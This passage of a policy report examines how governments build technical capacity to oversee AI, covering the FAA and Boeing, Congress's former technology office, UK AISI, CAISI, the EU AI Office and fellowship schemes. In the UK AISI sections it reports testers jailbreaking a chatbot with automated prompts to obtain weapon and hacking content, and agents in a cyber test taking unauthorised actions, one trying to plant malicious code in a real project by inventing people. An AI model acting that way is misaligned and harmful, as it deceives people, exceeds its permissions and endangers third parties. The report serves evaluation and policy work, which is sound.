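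The FAA's problems went beyond a shortage of expertise. After an 18-month investigation, a House committee reported in September 2020 that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists when Boeing objected. In one case, FAA engineers thought that debris from a failing engine could cut the 737 MAX's rudder cables, but managers accepted Boeing's design. Hiring more engineers would not have changed that decision unless managers had listened to them.

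A committee appointed by the transportation secretary had reached a milder conclusion in January 2020, judging the delegation system effective and recommending improvements. American flying had become much safer during decades of delegation, which supports this view. In December 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the individuals manufacturers appoint. It also required manufacturers to disclose critical safety information, including details of systems like MCAS. A panel set up under that law reported in 2024 that Boeing's managers still had opportunities to retaliate against delegated staff.

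The inquiries were unusually thorough and had access to internal emails, but because they examined a failure, they can't show how often delegation worked or how often an FAA with more engineers would have caught a similar mistake.

### Congress's Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 so that legislators would not have to rely on the president's experts or on lobbyists. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on its board. When it closed, it had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million a year. That is more than $45 million in today's money, about three times CAISI's 2026 budget.

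A study usually began with a request from a congressional committee. If the board approved it, OTA staff assembled an advisory panel of outside experts and interested parties, including companies and unions. The staff commissioned papers, sent drafts to reviewers and published a report that set out options without recommending one. A study generally took one to two years. OTA produced about 750 studies on subjects from acid rain to computer security. In 1983 it found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so.

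Some members of Congress disliked OTA's findings. Supporters of President Reagan's missile defence plan attacked a 1984 OTA paper that doubted it could protect the whole country. When Republicans won both chambers in 1994, they promised to cut Congress's own spending. Critics called OTA slow and said other bodies could do its work. Its defenders included Amo Houghton, a Republican who had run the glass company Corning. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995 but never repealed the law that created it.

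No single body replaced OTA. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, and the National Academies, a non-profit scientific institution, produces longer studies on commission. GAO began technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. House members proposed $6 million to revive OTA that year, but the final budget left it out. The British and European parliaments still have small technology assessment offices.

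The evidence for OTA's value is mostly testimony and individual cases like the lie detector law. Nobody has shown that Congress passed worse technology laws after 1995, and it would be hard to separate the effect of losing OTA from the effect of the cuts to committee staff in the same year.

### How far these lessons apply to AI

The pay gap is much larger in AI than in finance. Anthropic's average staff cost is nearly seven times UK AISI's top salary, so a pay rise like the SEC's would leave most of the gap. The finding that people who took a pay cut were more likely to stay is encouraging for a unit that recruits on its mission, and is also a reason to avoid bonuses for output. An agency can easily count how many model evaluations someone finishes, but the most valuable one may be slow because the tester noticed something odd and kept looking.

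The reassuring results on the revolving door apply poorly to AI. Most SEC lawyers who left for private practice joined law firms, many of which had work for lawyers who had been tough regulators. An official who tests frontier models can do similar work at only a few companies, the ones whose models the official tests, so offending one of them closes off a large share of future jobs. A long ban on joining them would also deter more recruits than it would in finance, where people have many other employers. But because there are so few companies, an agency can record which officials handled which developer and re-examine their decisions when they leave. It will be many years before researchers have 284 comparable AI cases to analyse.

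Fees look promising for AI, and New York's oversight office will be an early test. Frontier developers in the United States don't need permission to release a model, so they would not be paying for faster approval. That removes the main danger in the FDA's arrangement, but it also gives companies less reason to support the fee. If a government did require approval before release, the FDA's deadline problem would be worse for AI, because a ten-month review would take longer than the time between a leading company's models. With only a handful of companies paying, losing one would also cause a budget shortfall.

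The 737 MAX is the closest parallel, because AI developers mostly test their own models and report the results. The FAA had decades of experience, detailed technical standards and the power to ground aircraft, and its engineers still missed a change in one system. AI regulators have fewer standards, and a developer can alter a model's safeguards or give it new tools after officials have read the safety report. A duty to report such changes would take little effort to meet, and it would have addressed one of the failures at Boeing. Aviation also has crash investigators and flight recorders to show what went wrong, while harm from AI may be much harder to trace to its cause.

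OTA's method would be too slow for questions about a particular model, since developers would release several new ones before a report came out. It would suit questions that change less, such as who should be liable for harm or how to judge whether an evaluation is sound. OTA's board was split equally between the parties, but that did not protect it when the majority in Congress wanted to save money. CAISI depends on the same yearly budget process.

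## Have technical units inside government worked?

Britain, the United States and the European Union have each hired scientists and engineers to test frontier models from inside government, with very different results. UK AISI has the most money and staff but cannot compel companies to do anything. The US unit, CAISI, has skilled people but a small budget and no legal power. The EU AI Office has legal powers, but its safety unit has only about 40 people.

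A technical unit inside government has to get access to the models, reach its own conclusions and persuade or force someone to act on them. The table compares the three units on five points.

| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office's safety unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Part of the science department | Part of the Commerce Department, with staff also reporting informally to the White House | Part of the European Commission |
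| Legal power | None | None | Since August 2026, the office can demand information, test models and impose fines |
| Access to models | Voluntary, interrupted in September 2026 | Voluntary | Compulsory for models on the EU market |
| Published results | Frequent, though many findings stay private | Stopped in June 2026 | Too early to judge |
| Effect on companies or ministers | Companies fix flaws it reports, and its staff advise the prime minister | Little influence on the main decisions of 2026 | First formal requests for information in August 2026 |

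None of the three is independent in the way a court is. The AI Security Institute is a directorate of a government department, CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the safety unit answers to the European Commission, which also wants to promote European AI. Politicians control their budgets and can change their tasks.

### What UK AISI does with its access

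UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, its then director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). Much of the work is trying to get past a model's safeguards. In one session that The Star described, a chatbot refused to list what someone would need to make anthrax. The testers used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it produced a recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

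The institute reports such flaws to the developer, which tries to fix them and reports back. Anthropic gave a similar account in September 2025, according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. It said that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and that their findings had informed changes to its defences. Both sides gain from describing the relationship this way, since the institute has a budget to justify and the company wants credit for openness. But the institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, so fixing one model has not made the next one safe.

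Some of the institute's influence does not depend on access. Beaumont writes that governments, companies and academics use Inspect, its free testing software. An outside researcher can therefore run similar tests on any model open to the public.

The institute has also made a serious mistake. Between 25 and 28 July 2026 it ran 122 tests with seven models on simulated corporate networks, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). The testers had left the internet connected and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the tests, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it.

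A human rejected the code, and investigators found no harm. The tests gave useful evidence of how agents behave without restraints, but they also exposed a stranger to an attack from a government laboratory. The institute reported the episode publicly, and Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations afterwards.

### Claude Mythos in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It decided against a public release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave the model to about 40 organisations, of which it named only 12. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing.

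The AI Security Institute published its findings six days after the announcement. It could work that quickly because it had been building cyber tests since 2023. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of the expert-level versions, which no model could complete before April 2025.

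The harder test, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that finishes 3 of 10 could have a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The gap in average steps is better evidence that Mythos was stronger than earlier models.

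The institute also noted that its simulated networks had no defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore suggested that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but did not show whether it could attack well-defended ones. Anthropic gains commercially when people believe Mythos is uniquely powerful, so a hospital or bank needed an estimate of the model's abilities from someone else.

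A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The institute had estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

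#### Which American agencies had the model

Access to Anthropic's Mythos model varied among US agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects military networks, was using it, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). At the time, the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. CAISI was reportedly testing the model too.

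The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps banks, power plants and other essential services defend their networks, received a briefing on Anthropic's Mythos model but at first had no access to it. Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) also reports that CISA had already lost more than a third of its workforce. The agency got full access around 10 June, about nine weeks after the model's announcement, according to Developments Today's *CISA reportedly gains a powerful new cyber AI tool* (2026). About eight days earlier, a presidential order had told CISA to help design the government's classified cyber tests for such models.

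British intelligence agencies got access to Mythos through UK AISI, a single unit that had an established relationship with Anthropic and could serve the rest of the government. In the United States, the Treasury and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, were still negotiating access for civilian agencies two weeks after the announcement.

#### Who made the American decisions

Anthropic made the first decisions by choosing who would get the model. The White House then became involved, mostly through political appointees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on 17 April. IFP writes that the administration hastily set up a task force across several agencies, while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks.

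Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes who influenced the government's response to Mythos. Politico named seven officials who took part in the White House's initial response, and none of them worked for CAISI. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, Anthropic's version for general use, which cut off foreign users. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence. Wiles and Bessent pressed the Commerce Department to reopen access, and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, was among the others who influenced the outcome.

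Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety work, so we would expect it to favour a stronger CAISI. But its account fits the reports Axios published in April, which also named Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross. We cannot tell from either whether CAISI's tests were good. The officials who made the decisions had other sources of advice and no duty to use CAISI's.

### Which unit the companies credit

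Developers publish a *system card* with a new model to describe its tests and risks. Transformer found that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none that CAISI discovered. Companies write the cards themselves and do not have to credit anyone, so this is good evidence that UK AISI's work reaches the people who can fix the flaws.

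It is weaker evidence that CAISI does little. CAISI tested at least the earlier GPT-5.5 before release, since OpenAI's card for that model has separate sections on cyber tests by CAISI and by UK AISI. CAISI may also share its findings privately. Anthropic's card came out in June, the month in which the administration stopped CAISI from publishing, and the government may not want companies to publicise CAISI's findings either.

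The cards also credit private testers. For example, Anthropic cites the non-profit METR to support its judgement that Mythos 5 is still well below Anthropic's own engineers at AI research.

### CAISI from April to November

The administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI in April 2026 and removed him after four days. Transformer attributes the decision partly to hostility towards Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. Most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that makes one. If officials rule out former employees of a company they dislike, they exclude a large share of an already small pool of candidates.

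Also in April, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage the unit. CAISI continued to publish, releasing an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on 1 May. Later that month the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and gave no explanation.

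A presidential order on 2 June directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. It let the director of the NSA decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. By 9 June the Wall Street Journal had reported that the White House had restricted CAISI, and the unit's reports on models stopped.

The best argument for the change is that the NSA has far more cyber expertise than CAISI, and that publishing details of a model's hacking ability could help attackers. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, accepted much of this in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios (Budd, 2026). He asked them to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and to publish where possible, because its reports had warned American companies about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. The order covers cyber abilities, so it does not explain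 why CAISI should also stop publishing on other subjects.

Fall resigned in July after about three months in the job, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of NIST became acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

By then OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. That fits the Crawford and Sobel model, in which a company benefits when the regulator can make its own measurements. OpenAI may also have hoped that a stronger federal unit would reduce the demand for state laws.

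In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By early November the White House had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally, two former officials told the Associated Press. The AP story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also reports that the unit still had no permanent head and had lost staff.

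Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that embarrass technology companies. Supporters reply that a unit close to the president may gain prominence and money. The British case partly supports their view, because UK AISI is close to the prime minister too. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in September the government also made her the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to its AI taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). But UK AISI kept publishing and had its own full-time director, whereas CAISI had stopped publishing and lost its full-time director before it moved closer to the president.

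### What would a fully equipped CAISI cost?

IFP estimated how many people CAISI would need for each task that the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan gave it. It estimated that doing all of the tasks would cost up to $84 million a year, compared with about $15 million in 2026. A limited version that could run basic tests and set baseline standards would cost $26 million.

| Item | Cost per year |
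|---|---|
| Bring frontier AI expertise into government | $3.5 million |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitor the field and run evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Share findings and work with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Support staff, other overheads, contracts and computing | Up to $32 million |
| Total | Up to $84 million |

The first four items add up to $52 million. IFP adds one support employee for every six to ten technical staff, then 10% for other overheads. It then adds 10% of that sum for outside contracts and 8% for computing. Under these published assumptions, the total is $74 million to $79 million, slightly less than the $84 million figure.

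The cost per person looks realistic. With these allowances, IFP's $350,000 for a senior employee becomes:

$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000 per employee.

In its 2027 budget request, the administration requested $16.05 million more for CAISI, to support 34 new posts among other things, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). That is about $472,000 a post, close to the IFP figure. At IFP's rate, $84 million would employ about 185 people.

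IFP's flat salary is too low for senior researchers, but doubling it for 40 of the 185 staff would add only about $8 million a year to CAISI's salary bill.

IFP's more doubtful assumption is that a set of evaluations will run for many years before it needs major updates, so that the engineers who built it can move on to other work. No model had finished either of UK AISI's two simulated attacks before April 2026, but by mid-May one model had finished both. The institute wrote that it would now have to build networks with active defenders to tell the strongest models apart. The $24.6 million for developing evaluations, the most expensive of the four tasks, will probably not shrink.

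Computing could also cost much more. IFP's 8% comes to less than $6 million a year, and five times as much computing would add about $23 million. UK AISI let Mythos process up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, in each simulated attack. The model's performance kept improving up to that limit, and the institute expected it to improve further with more tokens. A government that spends too little on computing will therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with the same model.

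Other agencies might do some of the work. IFP expects the energy and homeland security departments to help with tests on weapons, and the June order gave classified cyber tests to the NSA and others. Overall, roughly $75 million to $115 million a year seems reasonable for the tasks on the list. IFP supports a larger CAISI, and it consulted people at evaluation organisations, who may be inclined to think evaluation needs more staff.

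IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of the national budget that Britain spends on UK AISI. That figure is less useful, because testing a model costs the same in a large country as in a small one.

#### Where the money could come from

The president's request would raise CAISI's budget to $27 million, almost exactly the cost of IFP's limited version. It sets aside $5 million for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models. The administration sent the request to Congress in April, two months before stopping CAISI from publishing.

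IFP suggests that NIST could also move money from its main research account. The same request would cut that account from $1,249 million to $729 million. About $405 million of the cut comes from one-off projects that Congress had added, but the remaining $115 million or so would make it harder for NIST to fund CAISI from the account. Another suggestion is a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support NIST's work. If AI companies paid into it, they would be funding the unit that tests them, and they could stop paying at any time.

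### Bills to give CAISI a legal basis

No law sets out CAISI's responsibilities, so an administration can change them at will. After the 2024 Senate bill failed, the House science committee took up another bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, in June 2026. Transformer reports that the bill would write CAISI's current work into law and raise its budget to $20 million, the most a House spending rule allowed. It would also order a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and have more authority.

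The Great American AI Act, a more ambitious draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would authorise $100 million. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors. The draft also included a clause overriding state AI laws that was too broad for most Democrats, and Transformer judged that this left it almost no chance of passing before the new Congress.

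Some members of the science committee have discussed moving CAISI to the departments of Energy, State or War, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth and may be reluctant to publish bad news about an American product. The Energy Department has experience with national security research and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. But a move would take time, and the White House could overrule any of these departments as easily as it overruled Commerce.

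A legal basis would help CAISI recruit, since applicants could expect the unit to survive a change of president. Congress could still close it by cutting off its funding, as it did with its Office of Technology Assessment, which was also set up by law. To prevent a repeat of 2026, the law would have to specify who can dismiss the director and require CAISI to publish its results unless there is a stated security reason to withhold them.

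### The EU's legal powers

The EU AI Office has not had to rely on developers' voluntary cooperation since its enforcement powers began in August 2026. Henna Virkkunen had pointed to those powers when an MEP asked, after the news about Mythos, whether the EU could enforce its rules (Pisonero Hernández). The office began with the mildest of these powers, requests for information.

Requests are a sensible start for a small team because the companies do most of the work. An evaluation would need engineers, computing power and tests that the office trusts. The lead scientific adviser and the head of the safety unit would be best placed to prepare those tests, but both posts were still empty in autumn 2025, less than a year before the powers began.

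Mythos shows how far behind the EU was without those powers. Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency that helps the AI Office, access to the model. After months of talks, ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026. Anthropic had released its successor, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, but ENISA did not have it. UK AISI had published its first results within a week of the Mythos announcement in April.

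The new powers may not fully solve this problem. The AI Act applies to models that a provider puts on the EU market, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations. The office could use Fable 5.1, the general-use version built on the same underlying model. But it would need to test the model without Fable's safeguards, and a company might dispute the office's legal right to do that.

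The US government could also tell a company to withhold a model that the AI Office had asked to examine. The office could fine the company or restrict the product in Europe, but a restriction would also hurt the European businesses that use it.

### When Washington stopped the tests

UK AISI's access to models is voluntary, so companies can withhold it. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it, although it gave access to comparable American organisations. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a major model had bypassed the institute in this way, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The company gave no explanation for its decision.

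A reason emerged two weeks later. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which cites Politico, Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the American government had tested them. An official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. The institute had lost access because of a foreign government's decision, and the companies' goodwill could not have preserved that access.

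The White House had reversed its decision by 11 October, after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The interruption had lasted about six weeks and affected at least one major release, though the institute still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release in early September.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, called the first refusal "just the start" and said that any British strategy relying on the institute for more than two years "is unserious". McBride expects Washington to increasingly treat its AI lead as a security asset. The quick reversal is evidence against the strongest form of that prediction. It also shows that Britain's access now depends partly on relations between ministers, which can change faster than a technical agreement.

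Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights, said that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer for testing has "no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Compulsory testing would help with models that companies sell in Britain, but it would not have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1, which nobody in Britain could buy.

### Results that stay private

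UK AISI shares many of its findings only with certain government agencies and companies. Publishing a working method of getting a chatbot to give instructions for making a weapon would be dangerous until the developer fixed the flaw. Discretion may also encourage companies to cooperate, since few would give an unfinished model to a tester who published every weakness. But outsiders have to trust the institute's account of its unpublished work, including its claim that companies fix the flaws it reports.

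The Mythos evaluation shows that a unit can publish useful results without helping attackers. The institute reported the model's success rates, the test conditions and the tests' limitations, but left out the attacks themselves. CAISI did something similar with DeepSeek before June.

When publication stops completely, the public loses information, researchers can no longer check CAISI's methods, and state officials, who have few specialists to help them read long safety reports, lose a second opinion. The NSA can share classified results with some developers, but civil society and foreign governments will usually see nothing.

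### Expertise without authority

Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but neither the government nor the companies had to listen to it. President Trump prefers a voluntary policy. In September he asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a new safety pact, and the Associated Press found that the administration had not said how it would monitor them. CAISI could monitor the companies, but it has no authority to do so.

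The export controls on Mythos and Fable suggest that a technical unit does not need its own legal powers. The American government took a model off the foreign market within days. It had plenty of authority and some expertise, but in different offices. Authority and expertise were also separated at the Federal Aviation Administration, where managers overruled engineers in the same agency.

UK AISI has no more legal authority than CAISI, but ministers seem to use its work. On 29 November its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and his office published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They warned that AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to control it, according to BriefTea's *Burnham pushes 2027 AI safety deal after DWP cyber attack*, a summary of a BBC report. On the day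 of publication, Burnham told MPs that attackers had probably used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions. He wants countries to agree global rules at the G20 summit in Manchester in 2027. He had already promised to pursue common safety standards, so the letter may have supported his policy more than it changed it.

British law has moved more slowly. Narayan planned in October to make companies that run critical infrastructure report more AI-related security breaches. That duty would apply to the victims of attacks, and AI developers would still be free to ignore the institute's findings.

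Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, says the institute is in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. If Parliament gave it the power to block a release, companies might stop showing it early versions of their models, when flaws are easiest to fix. Britain could avoid this by keeping the institute as a tester and giving a separate regulator the power to act on its findings. That regulator would need enough technical staff of its own to judge when the findings justified blocking a release.

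## Have fellowships, secondments and hiring drives worked?

A government that cannot hire enough permanent specialists can bring some in for a year or two. In a fellowship, a non-profit usually chooses the specialist and often pays the stipend. In a secondment, an employer lends the government a member of staff, who keeps their old job. In a hiring drive, the government recruits many people at once and pays them itself.

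TechCongress, an American fellowship programme, began because of the dependence on industry that McCarty describes. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reports that the programme's founder, Travis Moore, once had to work out a congressman's position on a cybersecurity bill. Nobody in Congress could answer his technical questions, so he asked a big technology company, and felt "deeply uncomfortable" doing so.

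### Fellowships

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs the oldest programme, which began in 1973 with seven fellows in Congress. It accepts scientists with doctorates and experienced engineers from every field, and few of them work on AI. TechCongress places technologists with members of Congress and committees. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded in 2022, focuses on AI and biotechnology.

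| | AAAS | TechCongress | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 148 fellows in 2025–26 | 130 fellows placed by December 2025 | More than 100 fellows and alumni by 2026 |
| Length | One year, renewable in some agencies | 10 or 12 months | Up to two years |
| Placements | 102 in federal agencies, 38 in Congress | Congress | Agencies, Congress and think tanks |
| Main payers | Federal agencies, foundations and non-profits | Foundations, with no corporate money | Philanthropy, at first Open Philanthropy |
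| What fellows did next | Policy, academia, industry or non-profit work | 35 became full-time congressional staff | All who had finished stayed in policy, by an early count |

The 38 AAAS fellows in Congress include six AI specialists, according to AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026). The whole programme has shrunk by about 45% since 2023, when it placed more than 270 people. Federal budgets are a likely reason, because agencies often pay for the fellows they host. USAID, the American foreign aid agency, hosted 133 AAAS fellows between 2018 and 2022 and paid their stipends and travel. The Trump administration closed it in 2025.

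Horizon has grown from a first cohort of 15 (*Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*) to a network of more than 100 (Binghamton University, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, 2026). Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, set aside nearly $3 million for the first cohort, or a little under $200,000 per fellow, which probably covered training and administration as well as pay. The per-fellow figure is less than half of what IFP's assumptions imply for a CAISI employee, although many fellows are much more junior. Host offices get fellows for free, so their willingness to take them is weak evidence that they would pay for the same help.

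#### What fellows do

The most detailed evaluation, Shorr's *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, dates from 2018 and draws on interviews with only ten TechCongress fellows and seven of the senior staff who had supervised them. Moore helped to shape the questions, and Shorr acknowledged that the project did not try to judge performance or look for weaknesses.

Seven of the ten fellows had worked on letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies, six had prepared hearings and five had taken part in office meetings. Only two had worked on bills and one on amendments. The fellow who worked on amendments wanted to attach ideas to bills that already had a good chance of passing.

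Supervisors particularly valued having fellows in meetings with lobbyists and other visitors, because the fellows could tell when a technical claim was wrong. One fellow noticed in the first month that an agency had failed to update its privacy protections as the law required. Fellows therefore seem well suited to checking the claims of experts with a stake in the outcome, which, unlike passing a bill, does not take years.

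Technical knowledge was not always what made a fellow useful. One fellow, who had more policy experience than most, credited their success more to being an activist than to being an engineer. Another warned fellows against overconfidence outside their own field. One supervisor said AAAS fellows found it hard to move beyond their research specialty. This matters for AI because an office with one technical fellow will ask that person about chips, privacy and copyright as well as model safety.

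#### Laws that fellows worked on

TechCongress' *Our Impact* credits fellows with helping to organise the Senate hearing at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified, and helping to draft a House report on technology monopolies. It also credits them with "driving enactment" of a 2021 law against imports made with forced labour in Xinjiang. That law passed with almost no opposition, so it would probably have passed without a fellow's help.

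The engineering society IEEE-USA documents how, from 2016 to 2022, seven science fellows in succession worked on a bill to create a foundation that supports energy research. The bill passed in 2022, but it could have stalled at any handover between fellows. The case is good evidence that fellows can keep a neglected bill alive, though we can't tell whether permanent staff would have done it faster.

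Fellows cannot point to a general AI safety law as a result of their work. Some worked for senators who led the 2023 AI forums, but extra technical help could not secure the votes to pass one.

#### Short terms and few permanent jobs

Fellows in Shorr's interviews could take on serious work within two months, but several people said fellows became fully effective after about a year, when most fellowships end. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Bordelon that this rotation does not really address the shortage.

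Moore said in 2023 that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress and just under a third could. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of the 130 fellows, or 27%, had become full-time staff by the end of 2025. The gap between how many want to stay and how many do suggests that Congress has more willing specialists than jobs for them. A larger budget for committee staff would fix that, unlike more fellowships.

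#### Other countries

Australia copied the AAAS model. In 2018 its government began a three-year pilot that placed early- and mid-career scientists in federal departments, and it later made the scheme permanent, according to *From Bench to Bureaucracy*. Britain has smaller schemes in which public research funders pay for academics to work in government departments and for doctoral students to spend about three months at Parliament's science office. These schemes cover all of science. A student can write a briefing on AI in three months, but that is too little time to follow a bill through Parliament.

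#### Why the effect is hard to measure

AAAS received more than 130 applications for its first six AI fellowships in Congress in 2023, according to Knowledgespeak, so it chose fewer than one in twenty. Applicants had two weeks to apply, and successful ones had two more to settle their affairs and move to Washington. People willing to do that were already keen on public service, and the selectors picked the strongest. Many might have found a government job without the programme.

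For this reason, high rates of staying in policy are weak evidence of a fellowship's effect by themselves. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a review for charitable donors, reported that every fellow who had finished was still in policy or public service. All the fellows interviewed felt that Horizon had influenced their choice, but the review considered it too early to assess the effect on careers with confidence. *Early Career Outcomes of Embedded Research Fellows*, a Canadian study of researchers placed in health organisations, found that fellows rated their improved readiness for work at 4.49 out of 5, but it could not show whether the fellowship caused their later success.

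A lottery would give a fairer comparison. Selectors would choose the outstanding candidates as usual, then draw lots among finalists they considered about equally good. Researchers would follow winners and losers for five years and count how many worked in government. If the fellowship raised that share from 30% to 60%, a study would need about 42 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A programme with six places a year would take seven years to reach 42 winners, but AAAS could do it in one. If the fellowship raised the share only from 50% to 60%, the study would need about 390 people in each group.

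To learn whether fellows improve policy, a programme could let more offices apply than it has fellows and choose that year's offices by lottery. Without the lottery, offices with fellows would look better partly because they already cared about technology. Shorr found that committee assignments explained seven of ten decisions to take a fellow. Experts who did not know which offices had won could then grade members' questions at hearings and check whether their bills contained measurable, enforceable duties. Researchers should also count each office's technical staff a few years later, because a former fellow may fill a job that another engineer would have taken.

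### Secondments

The main American law on secondments is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Universities, state governments and approved non-profits can use it to lend staff to federal agencies for up to two years, with a possible extension to four. The lender and the agency agree who pays. Companies cannot lend staff under the act. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that the act also allows non-profits such as Horizon to pay the salaries of fellows in agencies and Congress, so fellowships and secondments can overlap.

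IFP lists these assignments, along with unpaid loans of staff from other agencies, among the stopgaps for CAISI. It doubts that they would be enough even for its limited version of CAISI. To close that gap, universities and non-profits would have to lend about 24 people who can test frontier models, and replace them every two to four years. They have few such people, who are often testing models already.

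The European Commission borrows *seconded national experts*, who are mostly civil servants from member governments. Their home employer keeps paying their salary, and the Commission adds an allowance. A secondment can usually last up to four years in total. One advantage for the AI Office is that national authorities, which enforce most of the AI Act, would get back someone who knows how the Commission interprets it. But secondments move specialists around the public sector without adding any, and a small country with two AI specialists cannot easily lend one.

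UK AISI has mainly hired people directly. Someone who has resigned from a company has less reason to protect it than a secondee who is due to return.

Companies have also placed their own people inside government. In June 2025 the US Army appointed four technology executives, including senior people from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, as part-time officers in its reserve. They advise the Army on technology while keeping their company jobs. The US Tech Force, a larger experiment, is a hiring drive that includes company employees on leave.

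### Hiring drives

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI started the AI Talent Surge, which hired around 250 people in its first year, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. That was several times the staff CAISI can afford today. The recruits went to many agencies, and much of their work concerned the government's own use of AI, so only part of the hiring added to safety regulation.

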